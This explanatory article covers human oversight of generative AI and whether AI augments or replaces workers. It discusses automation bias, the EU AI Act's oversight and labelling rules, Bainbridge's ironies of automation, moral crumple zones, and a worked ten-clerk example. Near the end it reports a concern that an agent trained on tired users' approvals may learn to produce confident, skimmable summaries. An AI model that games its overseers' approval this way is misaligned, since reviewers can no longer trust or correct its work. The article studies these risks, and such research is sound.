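# Human oversight of generative AI outputs, and whether AI augments or replaces workers

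## What human oversight, augmentation and replacement mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Companies and public bodies use it to draft letters, summarise files, write programs and answer customers. When they introduce it, many promise that a person will stay in control of what the system produces, and that the system will augment staff instead of replacing them. Researchers on human oversight, who draw on law, psychology and computer science, study the first promise, and labour economists study the second. Both promises use words with more than one meaning, so an employer can keep either promise in one sense while breaking it in another.

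### Why generated output is hard to check

Older AI systems at work mostly returned a single small output, such as a credit score or the probability that a scan shows a tumour, and the person overseeing the system had only that to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts this with using a large language model, the kind of generative AI that writes text. The user must judge a long answer or a block of code, often with no single correct version to compare it with. For example, two competent clerks would answer the same complaint differently, and both letters might be acceptable.

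Fluency adds to the difficulty. A language model learns which words tend to occur near each other, but this training doesn't test whether a sentence is true. *Controlling Context* (2025), a study of generative AI in chip design and similar precise work, explains that the model's text can therefore be right in form but wrong in meaning. A hallucination is invented content that the system presents as fact. Correctness may also depend on where the text will be used. For example, a letter promising a refund within fourteen days is accurate only if the company sending it has that policy. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) compares generative AI output to testimony. Readers may defer even to a wrong answer because it is written in confident natural language and they absorb it into their own reasoning.

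AI agents give the checker even more to do. An agent is a generative AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, with little human input between them. Its overseer has to follow its plans and intermediate actions as well as its final product, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that these arrive faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Verification cost is the time and money it takes to establish that an output is good enough to use.

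### Three arrangements of human oversight

Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people monitor, check, correct, override or stop an AI system. Review is the form of oversight in which a person checks an output before or after someone uses it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions that everyday use of the term leaves out. An organisation must deliberately assign particular people to oversight and train them, and the oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The organisation may want these people only to take over when the system fails, or to find its errors, or, most ambitiously, to work with the system so well that the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

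Practitioners usually speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace this metaphor with a causal test of whether the output would take effect if the person did nothing. Applying the test to everyday office work gives three arrangements.

- **Approval.** A person must sign off each output, and without the signature nothing happens. Baum and Laux call this person a "gate"; the common label is human in the loop.
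- **Monitoring.** The system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. The person is now a "switch", or a human on the loop.
- **Sampling.** A person looks at some of the outputs afterwards, in a daily log or a weekly audit. Any correction comes too late for the output in question and changes only how the system behaves in future. A batch that someone checks before release does not count as sampling in this sense, because the checker can still stop each item.

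Approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the person does not respond. On an older scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) records a further label, human out of the loop, for systems that run without direct human input or intervention. Someone may still have set limits for such a system in advance, and Baum and Laux count this as "anticipatory" control as long as that person can inspect the results and revise the limits.

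Approval is not necessarily the strictest of these arrangements. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every draft without reading it oversees nothing, even if no draft can proceed without that click, and Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better. This matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), similarly describes a process as in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

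Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition, which separates errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, from errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice.

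*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a 2017 experiment in which participants prescribed medicines with software that raised safety alerts. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without it. These were simple alerts from before generative AI, so the percentages do not carry over to drafted letters or code, but they show how an average benefit can conceal harm in the cases where a person was supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

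### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide a job into tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults patients, coordinates with other physicians and manages staff. Automation means that AI performs a task that a person used to perform. Replacement, which economists also call substitution, is automation that leaves fewer people employed in the work. Automation can occur without replacement because it has opposing effects. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the employer needs fewer people for the automated task, but higher productivity raises output and new kinds of task may appear.

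Automation also affects the tasks that remain. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that computers take over routine work that people can write down as rules, and so amplify workers' advantage in problem-solving, adaptability and creativity. He illustrates this with the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. Suppose a letter is good only if the clerk has the facts right and the wording is right. If the wording is right half the time, raising the reliability of the facts from 80% to 90% yields five more good letters per hundred. If a machine makes the wording right 90% of the time, the same improvement yields nine more, so the clerk's care over the facts becomes more valuable.

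Bank tellers are the usual historical example. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet Autor reports that teller employment grew from 500,000 to roughly 550,000 between 1980 and 2010. Tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but branches became cheaper to run and banks, helped by deregulation, opened more of them in cities. Tellers' work also shifted from handling cash to selling services. The figures end in 2010, and tellers shrank as a share of all US employment even over that period. Autor does not treat the case as a rule. He argues that workers gain if they supply the tasks that the machine makes more valuable, if new workers cannot easily move into those tasks, and if customers buy enough more of the product as its price falls.

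The effect of automation on workers also depends on which tasks it removes. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine record-keeping, much of which computers later took over. Accounting clerks lost filing and basic arithmetic but kept the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the skilled work of tracking and pricing. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%, because far more people could now do the job. Across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, Autor and Thompson find that wages rise when an occupation comes to require more expertise, and that employment tends to move in the opposite direction.

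Newer work agrees with them on pay but not on jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries, in which automation that lowers the expertise a job requires predicts job loss as well as stagnant wages. So researchers still disagree on whether this kind of automation raises or lowers employment.

AI's effect on a job also depends on how closely the job's tasks are tied together. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes weak bundles, from which AI can take one task and leave a narrower job, from strong bundles, which stay whole. Firms can also usually automate in part, and *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models automation as a matter of degree. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more, so a firm often does best to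 automate partway and keep people for the rest. Li and colleagues estimated the model on systems that interpret images. They expect it to extend to generated text but have not yet measured this.

### Three senses of augmentation

Specialists don't agree on what "augmentation" means. *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (2025), a paper on the US federal workforce, uses the word only when people must change how they use a skill, and uses "complementarity" when AI simply works alongside them. Distinguishing three other things clears up much of the confusion in public debate.

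Performance augmentation means that a person does a task better or faster with AI than without it. Timing the task and scoring the quality of the work are enough to measure it.

Augmentation in use means working with the AI on a task, by revising, questioning or learning, instead of handing the task over. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used a similar distinction to class 57% of conversations with Claude, a chatbot, as augmenting and 43% as automating. The study had no data on what people did with a response after they left the chat, so they may have heavily edited the responses from some conversations classed as automating.

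Augmentation in labour demand means that AI makes workers' skills more valuable, so employers want more of those skills or pay more for them. *New Frontiers* (2024), a study of new kinds of work in the United States between 1940 and 2018, uses the term in this sense. It found that innovations that augment an occupation raise demand for its workers, that automating innovations lower it, and that the negative effect has grown stronger over the last four decades. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define "pro-worker" technology similarly in *Building pro-worker AI*, though economists disagree about whether anyone can steer AI towards it. Pay is an imperfect sign of demand. Autor and Thompson, for example, trace the accounting clerks' higher wages partly to a smaller pool of people who could still do the work.

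AI can greatly improve workers' performance while doing little to augment their skills. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes an early experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The AI mostly took over the rough drafting and did little to complement the writers' skills. An employer couldn't tell from these results how many writers to keep.

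### Ten clerks and a drafting machine

To see how the definitions fit together, suppose ten clerks write letters to a company's customers. Each letter takes 24 minutes, so a clerk finishes 20 in an eight-hour day and the office sends 200. Then the company starts using AI to draft the letters.

In one office, all ten clerks use AI drafts and take 12 minutes per letter. The office sends 400 letters a day, many of them to customers who used to get a printed card. This is augmentation in performance for all ten clerks, but demand for their labour has held up only because there were another 200 letters worth writing. If the office had only 200 letters to send each day, five clerks could have done the work.

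A second office still produces 200 letters a day, but three clerks review the drafts and the other seven leave. Each reviewer handles about 67 letters a day, more than three times as many as before. This is augmentation in performance for three people and replacement for seven. Whether it is also augmentation in use depends on how the three spend their seven minutes on each draft. Management could truthfully announce that AI has made its letter-writers far more productive and that a person approves every letter, without mentioning the seven who left.

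In a third office, the drafts go straight to customers without review. The AI has automated the whole task, so no letter-writer is left for it to augment.

Suppose ten of each day's 200 drafts contain a serious mistake. Without review, all ten reach customers. If the three reviewers catch six, their detection rate (the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer catches) is 60%, and four faulty letters still go out every day with a person's approval. If the reviewers also needlessly rewrite 19 of the 190 sound drafts, their false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes or rejects) is 10%.

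Those three reviewers are both the company's safeguard and its augmented staff, so the debates about oversight and jobs both apply to them. Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to keep a process running may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. The reviewers may also lose skill, because they learned to recognise a good letter by writing thousands of them and no longer write any. Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more the system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness fade, until the operator is least ready when an intervention matters most.

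The O-ring argument doesn't apply to reviewers as it might to other workers, because better drafts leave them fewer mistakes to catch. The number of reviewers needed depends largely on how long management lets them spend on each letter. If they spend fourteen minutes on each of the 200 letters, the office needs six reviewers and loses four clerks, whereas at two minutes a letter it needs only one reviewer and loses nine clerks.

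## The case for requiring a person to review and answer for AI output

Supporters of mandatory review argue that an organisation that uses AI to draft letters, reports or decisions needs someone who reads the drafts, can change them and must explain them if they turn out to be wrong. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, find three arguments for this in earlier research. A person may catch the system's errors and biases, can bear responsibility for the outcome, and can take individual circumstances into account. Experiments can test whether reviewers catch errors, but not whether somebody ought to answer for a decision. The responsibility argument would still apply even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Corrêa and colleagues call human involvement "a normative and political choice", which a society might keep even if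 machines could do the overseeing.

### What a person can contribute

Suppose a town council has an AI system write a report on road safety outside a primary school. The system analyses five years of accident records, finds that accidents fell by half in the year after the council painted a new crossing, and recommends more crossings. The officer who edits the report remembers that roadworks closed the street for most of that year, so the crossing may have achieved nothing. The system could not allow for the closure because the accident records don't mention it.

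Cases like this are the best support for the claim that people notice what a system was not built to notice. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe it as a hope that people will judge unusual cases better than AI and bring in ethical and social considerations, and they report mixed evidence on whether reviewers do. The claim is also weaker when the system can search the council's roadworks notices for itself, and most convincing when nobody has written down the missing fact.

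Corrêa and colleagues illustrate the argument about individual circumstances with a teacher whose student keeps failing assignments. An automated assessment would apply the same standard to everyone, but the teacher talks to the student, learns of an undiagnosed learning disability or of younger siblings who need care at home, and offers a later deadline or another form of assessment. This benefit depends on the school arranging the work so that the teacher can have that conversation. A teacher who sees only a proposed grade and a button to confirm it has no more information about the student than the system had.

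Legal liability serves to compensate victims and deter others from causing the same harm. An AI system has no money to pay damages, does not fear penalties, and is not a person in law. Someone with legal standing must therefore answer for its output, but that could be a company, so the argument does not show that an employee must read the output first. A better reason for requiring a human reader is that accountability includes an obligation to explain and justify what one did. If nobody at the council read the report before publication, nobody there can say why it recommended more crossings.

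Corrêa and colleagues concede that overseers may rely too heavily on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They still find the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.

### Four conditions for control

Sterz and colleagues, a team from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, try to define when a person's oversight is effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and in their account an overseer is effective only if four conditions are met. There must be an action that would avert the risk (causal power), and the overseer must know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), be able to carry the action out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

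The council officer has causal power if she can hold the report back, or rewrite the passage about the crossing and have the council publish her version. She lacks it if the press office has already sent the AI draft to the printer, or if her manager routinely ignores her comments. Sterz and colleagues call such empty choices "pseudo-options" and distinguish them from real options that are merely unattractive. Delaying the report by a week is a real option, even though it may annoy everyone at the council.

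Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The officer needs the accident records, some knowledge of the street, and some understanding of what the system did with the records and where it tends to go wrong. If she receives only the finished text, she can correct its grammar and judge whether it sounds plausible, but she can't tell whether accidents really halved.

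Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. A person can lose it through no fault of character. Sterz and colleagues mention a person who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. By her eighth report of the afternoon, the officer may likewise be unable to keep her attention on the figures, even though she still has the records open and the authority to change the text.

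An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving other interests their due weight. If the officer proposed the crossing herself and hopes it will earn her a promotion, she has a motive to leave the flattering sentence unchanged. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager must pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfair selection. An employer can create such a conflict unintentionally, for example by rewarding staff for the number of reports they clear.

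On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. This connects the arguments about catching errors and about responsibility. If the council names the officer as accountable for the report but withholds the accident records from her, she is accountable in name but not morally responsible. Critics of human review argue that organisations often misplace blame in this way.

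The definition requires an overseer to know about the risk, so an officer who overlooks the roadworks does not meet it, however carefully she worked. The four conditions are therefore useful for explaining why a review failed but poor for predicting how often reviews will succeed. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because that depends on the setting. They say that linking working conditions to the four requirements will need considerable empirical research.

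### From one reviewer to an organisation

In a 2026 framework developed from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, Gaube and colleagues turned these conditions into questions an employer can ask. For monitoring, they ask whether the right information is available, and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. The roadworks notice might be in another department's files or in an appendix the council officer hasn't read, or she might read it without connecting it to the fall in accidents.

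For intervention, they ask whether the overseer is able to act and whether acting is feasible at that moment. Ability includes authority, skill and willingness. Feasibility depends on effort, cost and urgency. An officer with the authority to withdraw a report may still find it practically impossible to do so an hour before the council meets.

The framework also divides oversight into three roles. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs, as the officer does. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many outputs and changing the system or the way people use it. For example, if officers correct the same kind of error in a dozen road reports, someone who sees all twelve can give the system access to the roadworks notices, which carefully editing a single report would not do. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. Each role must be filled,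 though one person may fill more than one.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Legislators and courts have their own versions of control, and each picks out different parts of what Sterz and colleagues describe. The AI Act divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

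- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, the deployer appoints these people, who must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

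Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions cover causal power and epistemic access well, and self-control to some extent. The provisions do little to address fitting intentions directly, since the law regulates conduct and not motives, though heavy penalties give people a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list in Article 14 includes understanding the system's output but not its input. The council officer could interpret every sentence of the draft correctly and still not know that the roadworks were missing from the data.

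Neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of outputs per reviewer, and deployers remain free to organise their own resources. Article 14 specifies the number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

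The division of labour makes automation bias particularly difficult to address. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, while many of its causes, including workload and the working environment, lie with the deployer. A provider might think that displaying a warning is enough, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading that requires the provider to make the bias less likely. They also want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

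These duties cover only high-risk systems, so most office uses of generative AI probably fall outside them. The Commission has estimated that high-risk systems make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. A system that grades students could be high-risk, but one that drafts a council's road report probably would not be.

The duties also do not apply yet. According to *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the legislation, deployers' obligations start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Before the July 2026 amendments, deployers of Annex III systems had been preparing for August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, attributes the changes partly to delays in technical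 standards and national supervisory arrangements.

The same regulation softens the Act's general training duty. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI have a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they must take measures to support its development. Unlike Articles 14 and 26, this duty extends beyond high-risk systems, so the change matters for people who review ordinary letters and reports. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already limits decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. Corrêa and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has treated meaningful human intervention as contributing to fair decisions.

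### When review replaces a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" (the Act's words, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons) and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

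The council's road report could well come under this rule. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reads the Commission's guidelines as covering subjects from politics and public administration to health, consumer safety and science. The firm also reports that the review must be substantive, and that any material change by AI after the sign-off cancels the exception. So if a colleague has the AI system rewrite the conclusions after the officer approves the report, the council has to review the text again or label it.

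Responsibility under this rule lies with the organisation. The European Commission says in its FAQ that employees such as journalists, who act under their employer's instructions and control, do not count as separate deployers. The council would therefore carry the labelling duty, even though the exception depends on the officer's work. Supporters of review want the person who exercises judgment to answer for the result, but this rule partly separates those roles between the officer and the council.

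The rule also makes the quality of review matter more to readers. When a reviewed report has no label to alert them to be careful, they have to trust an editor whose work they can't see. It is uncertain how strictly authorities will check that work. The Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July, but another law firm, William Fry, notes that such guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means. The firm still expects national authorities to follow them closely.

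### Authorship, court filings and dismissals in the United States

Authorship under American copyright law depends on human control over creative expression. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the AI tools then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. The Office reasoned that a prompt conveys ideas and the system determines how to express them. People can still hold copyright in their own writing where it remains recognisable in the output, and in their creative arrangement or modification of AI material.

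In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The Supreme Court declined to take up the case in March 2026. The applicant had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the ruling does not settle how much a person must contribute when working with AI.

This test can give the opposite result from a test of oversight. A consultant who corrects three figures in an AI-written report and deletes a false claim about a crossing has reviewed it very well, but may have added very little that copyright protects. If another consultant rewrote the introduction in elegant prose but left the false claim in place, she would own the copyright in her introduction even though her review had failed.

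Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. The rule is much older than generative AI but makes no exception for it, and courts have applied it to lawyers who filed citations invented by AI. Under the American Bar Association's July 2024 ethics opinion, the amount of checking can vary with the tool and the task, but lawyers may not hand over their professional judgment. The lawyer who reviews the output is usually also the one who answers to the court for it, which is the arrangement supporters of human review have in mind.

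A California law of September 2026 deals with firing decisions made by AI alone. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, shows why the wording of such a rule matters. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer could arguably satisfy that ban by having a manager confirm the system's recommendation without thinking. But where an employer relied primarily on the system, the bill would also have required a person to review its output and to gather and consider other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file or a supervisor's evaluation. That second requirement comes close to what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access.

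### Whether anyone can prove that a review took place

One objection to all these rules is that a signature doesn't prove that the reviewer exercised judgment. A clerk who approves 200 letters without reading them leaves the same record as one who studied each letter. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control, and that regulators will find it hard to turn the legal requirements into testable criteria. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it is hard to prove automation bias distorted a decision, because one usually needs to know what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. A single approval also can't reveal automation bias, because it is a tendency that appears only over a series of decisions.

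Supporters reply that an organisation can document more than a signature. The Dagstuhl framework comes with a template that records what information overseers receive, how often they check, how they assess risk, when they should step in and why they decided as they did. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. These trials suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether harm fell afterwards.

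An article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, similarly predicts that deployers will need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. For the council, useful evidence would include the AI draft, the officer's changes, the records she opened and her reason for rejecting the claim about the crossing. The system's automatic logs would not be enough, since they may record what the software did but not what the officer considered.

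Documentation requirements can also weaken review. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers may stop overriding a system if they must file a report each time and doubt they could explain their decisions well. An employer could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons for a sample of approvals, so that agreeing with the AI is no longer a sure way to avoid paperwork.

Testing gives more direct evidence. The European Commission has supported an experiment on how human overseers behave, and an employer can plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the reviewers find. The employer needs to plant a fairly large number of errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the observed detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%.

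A test must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every draft will catch every error. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a theory that separates a person's ability to tell good from bad from their readiness to raise an alarm. Suppose a warning about automation bias makes the three reviewers in the letter-writing office more suspicious but no better at telling the letters apart, and they needlessly rewrite 57 of the 190 sound letters instead of 19. The standard version of the theory predicts that they will catch about 84% of the faulty letters, up from 60%. That improvement comes entirely from their greater readiness to reject letters, which also triples the number of good letters they rewrite. Laux and Ruschemeier raise the same concern about Article 14, which mentions the danger of trusting AI too much but not the danger of trusting it too little.

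Planted errors are also limited to those the test's designer thinks of, so they tend to be wrong figures, false dates and invented sources. Nobody had thought of the closed street outside the school until the officer remembered it. These tests can show whether reviewers read what they sign, but they are a poor measure of the ability to notice unexpected problems, which is a large part of what supporters value in a human reviewer.

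## The case that human review is a weak safeguard

Sceptics of human review expect many reviewers to do badly on such tests. They argue that people are poor at monitoring a system that is right most of the time, yet legislators and managers write rules as if people were good at it. They also argue that having a reviewer in place makes an organisation feel free to use a system it should have rejected, and that the organisation then blames the reviewer when something goes wrong. This second objection could be justified even where reviewers do fairly well.

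### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychological part of the argument is much older than generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators in industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated these plants partly because they thought operators were unreliable, but they left operators the tasks they could not automate. In practice, operators had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

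Taking over requires practice, which automation removes. An experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, a veteran may perform like a novice, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. In the letter-writing office, the reviewers' successors would never have written the letters themselves.

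Monitoring is difficult even for someone whose skills are fresh. Bainbridge cited studies in which highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" because a company installs the system for doing the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

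Bainbridge's argument only partly fits document review. Control-room operators watched displays that rarely changed, and they sometimes had only minutes or seconds to react. A clerk has a new letter to read each time and can usually stop to think. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her warning therefore applies most directly to reviewers with long queues, tight targets and few errors to find.

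### Rules that assume a capable overseer

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) analysed 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents on tools such as those that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

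Green finds flaws in all three approaches. Restrictions on solely automated decisions, like the ban in California's vetoed bill, invite rubber-stamping. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and he cites evidence that they err both in trusting algorithms and in overriding them. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were, while judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. None of the seven documents that ask for meaningful involvement defines it precisely. Several recommend explaining the algorithm to its overseer, but in some experiments explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones.

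Green also argues that rules requiring human oversight make matters worse by reassuring people. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to consult it, and if it may, the court has not dealt with its own concerns about errors and due process.

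Human review can reassure people without improving the AI's output. Studies find that people are more comfortable with AI in high-stakes settings when a human is involved. In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* imagines two hospitals that use the same AI tool, "DocBot", to write treatment plans. One applies the plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. If the doctors merely approve what DocBot proposes, the second hospital's patients trust their plans more even though the plans are no better.

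Green's evidence predates today's generative AI, and most of it concerns predictions. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for a risk score, which nobody can check when it is issued, but less so for a letter that promises a refund within fourteen days. A clerk can check that promise against the company's policy without being a better writer than the AI.

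### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automatic system handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake.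 American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish says the way regulators certify autopilots is also a cause. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's. A company could treat office AI the same way. If its policy says staff must check every draft, any false statement that reaches a customer counts as a failure of checking, however bad the drafts were.

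Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the investigators, and the police chief spoke of "sloppy" work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

These cases show how the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens. Elish gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not have seen the fault, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish writes about public perception, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer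 overall.

### When the user of an AI agent is also its overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight of AI agents fails partly because the user has two roles. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a customer database mainly wants the work done, but must also judge whether each step is safe. A pilot, by contrast, knows that supervising the autopilot is part of the job. The position paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment.

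An AI agent keeps asking users for permission to continue, and after enough requests they stop paying attention to what they approve. To judge a request properly, they would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools, its instructions to those tools and its exchanges with other software. Much of this is dense and some of it disappears, so users may be unable to find out even simple things, such as why the agent changed its plan. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

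Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Besides losing skills they no longer practise, users of AI agents may lose the habit of looking for evidence and considering other views, and beginners may never form it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

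The evidence for these claims is uneven. Much of it comes from early studies and from users' accounts of their own fatigue, and some of it is about chatbots rather than agents. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. That difference explains why adapting might be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

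### The reverse centaur

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist, connects weak review to job losses. In discussions of automation, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine. The publisher's description of his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), reproduced on the website Progressive Geographies, defines a "reverse centaur" as a person conscripted as the assistant to a dominant machine. One example is a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code.

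Another example appears in an essay by Doctorow on the site Bored Reading. A freelance writer produced a large summer reading guide, a job that would otherwise have needed dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow infers that the writer must have used AI and had no time to do the job well. In Doctorow's account, the writer's real function was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. This fits Elish's idea of the crumple zone and adds a motive, because the publisher saves the wages of the other people it would have hired.

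Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), says AI companies promise investors that an employer will dismiss a worker, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. Applied to the letter-writing office, this arrangement shows why an employer might not want careful review. When seven clerks leave, the employer keeps three and a half salaries and pays the AI company the same amount. If the employer then raises the time for each letter from seven minutes to fourteen, it needs three more reviewers, and its gain shrinks to half a salary.

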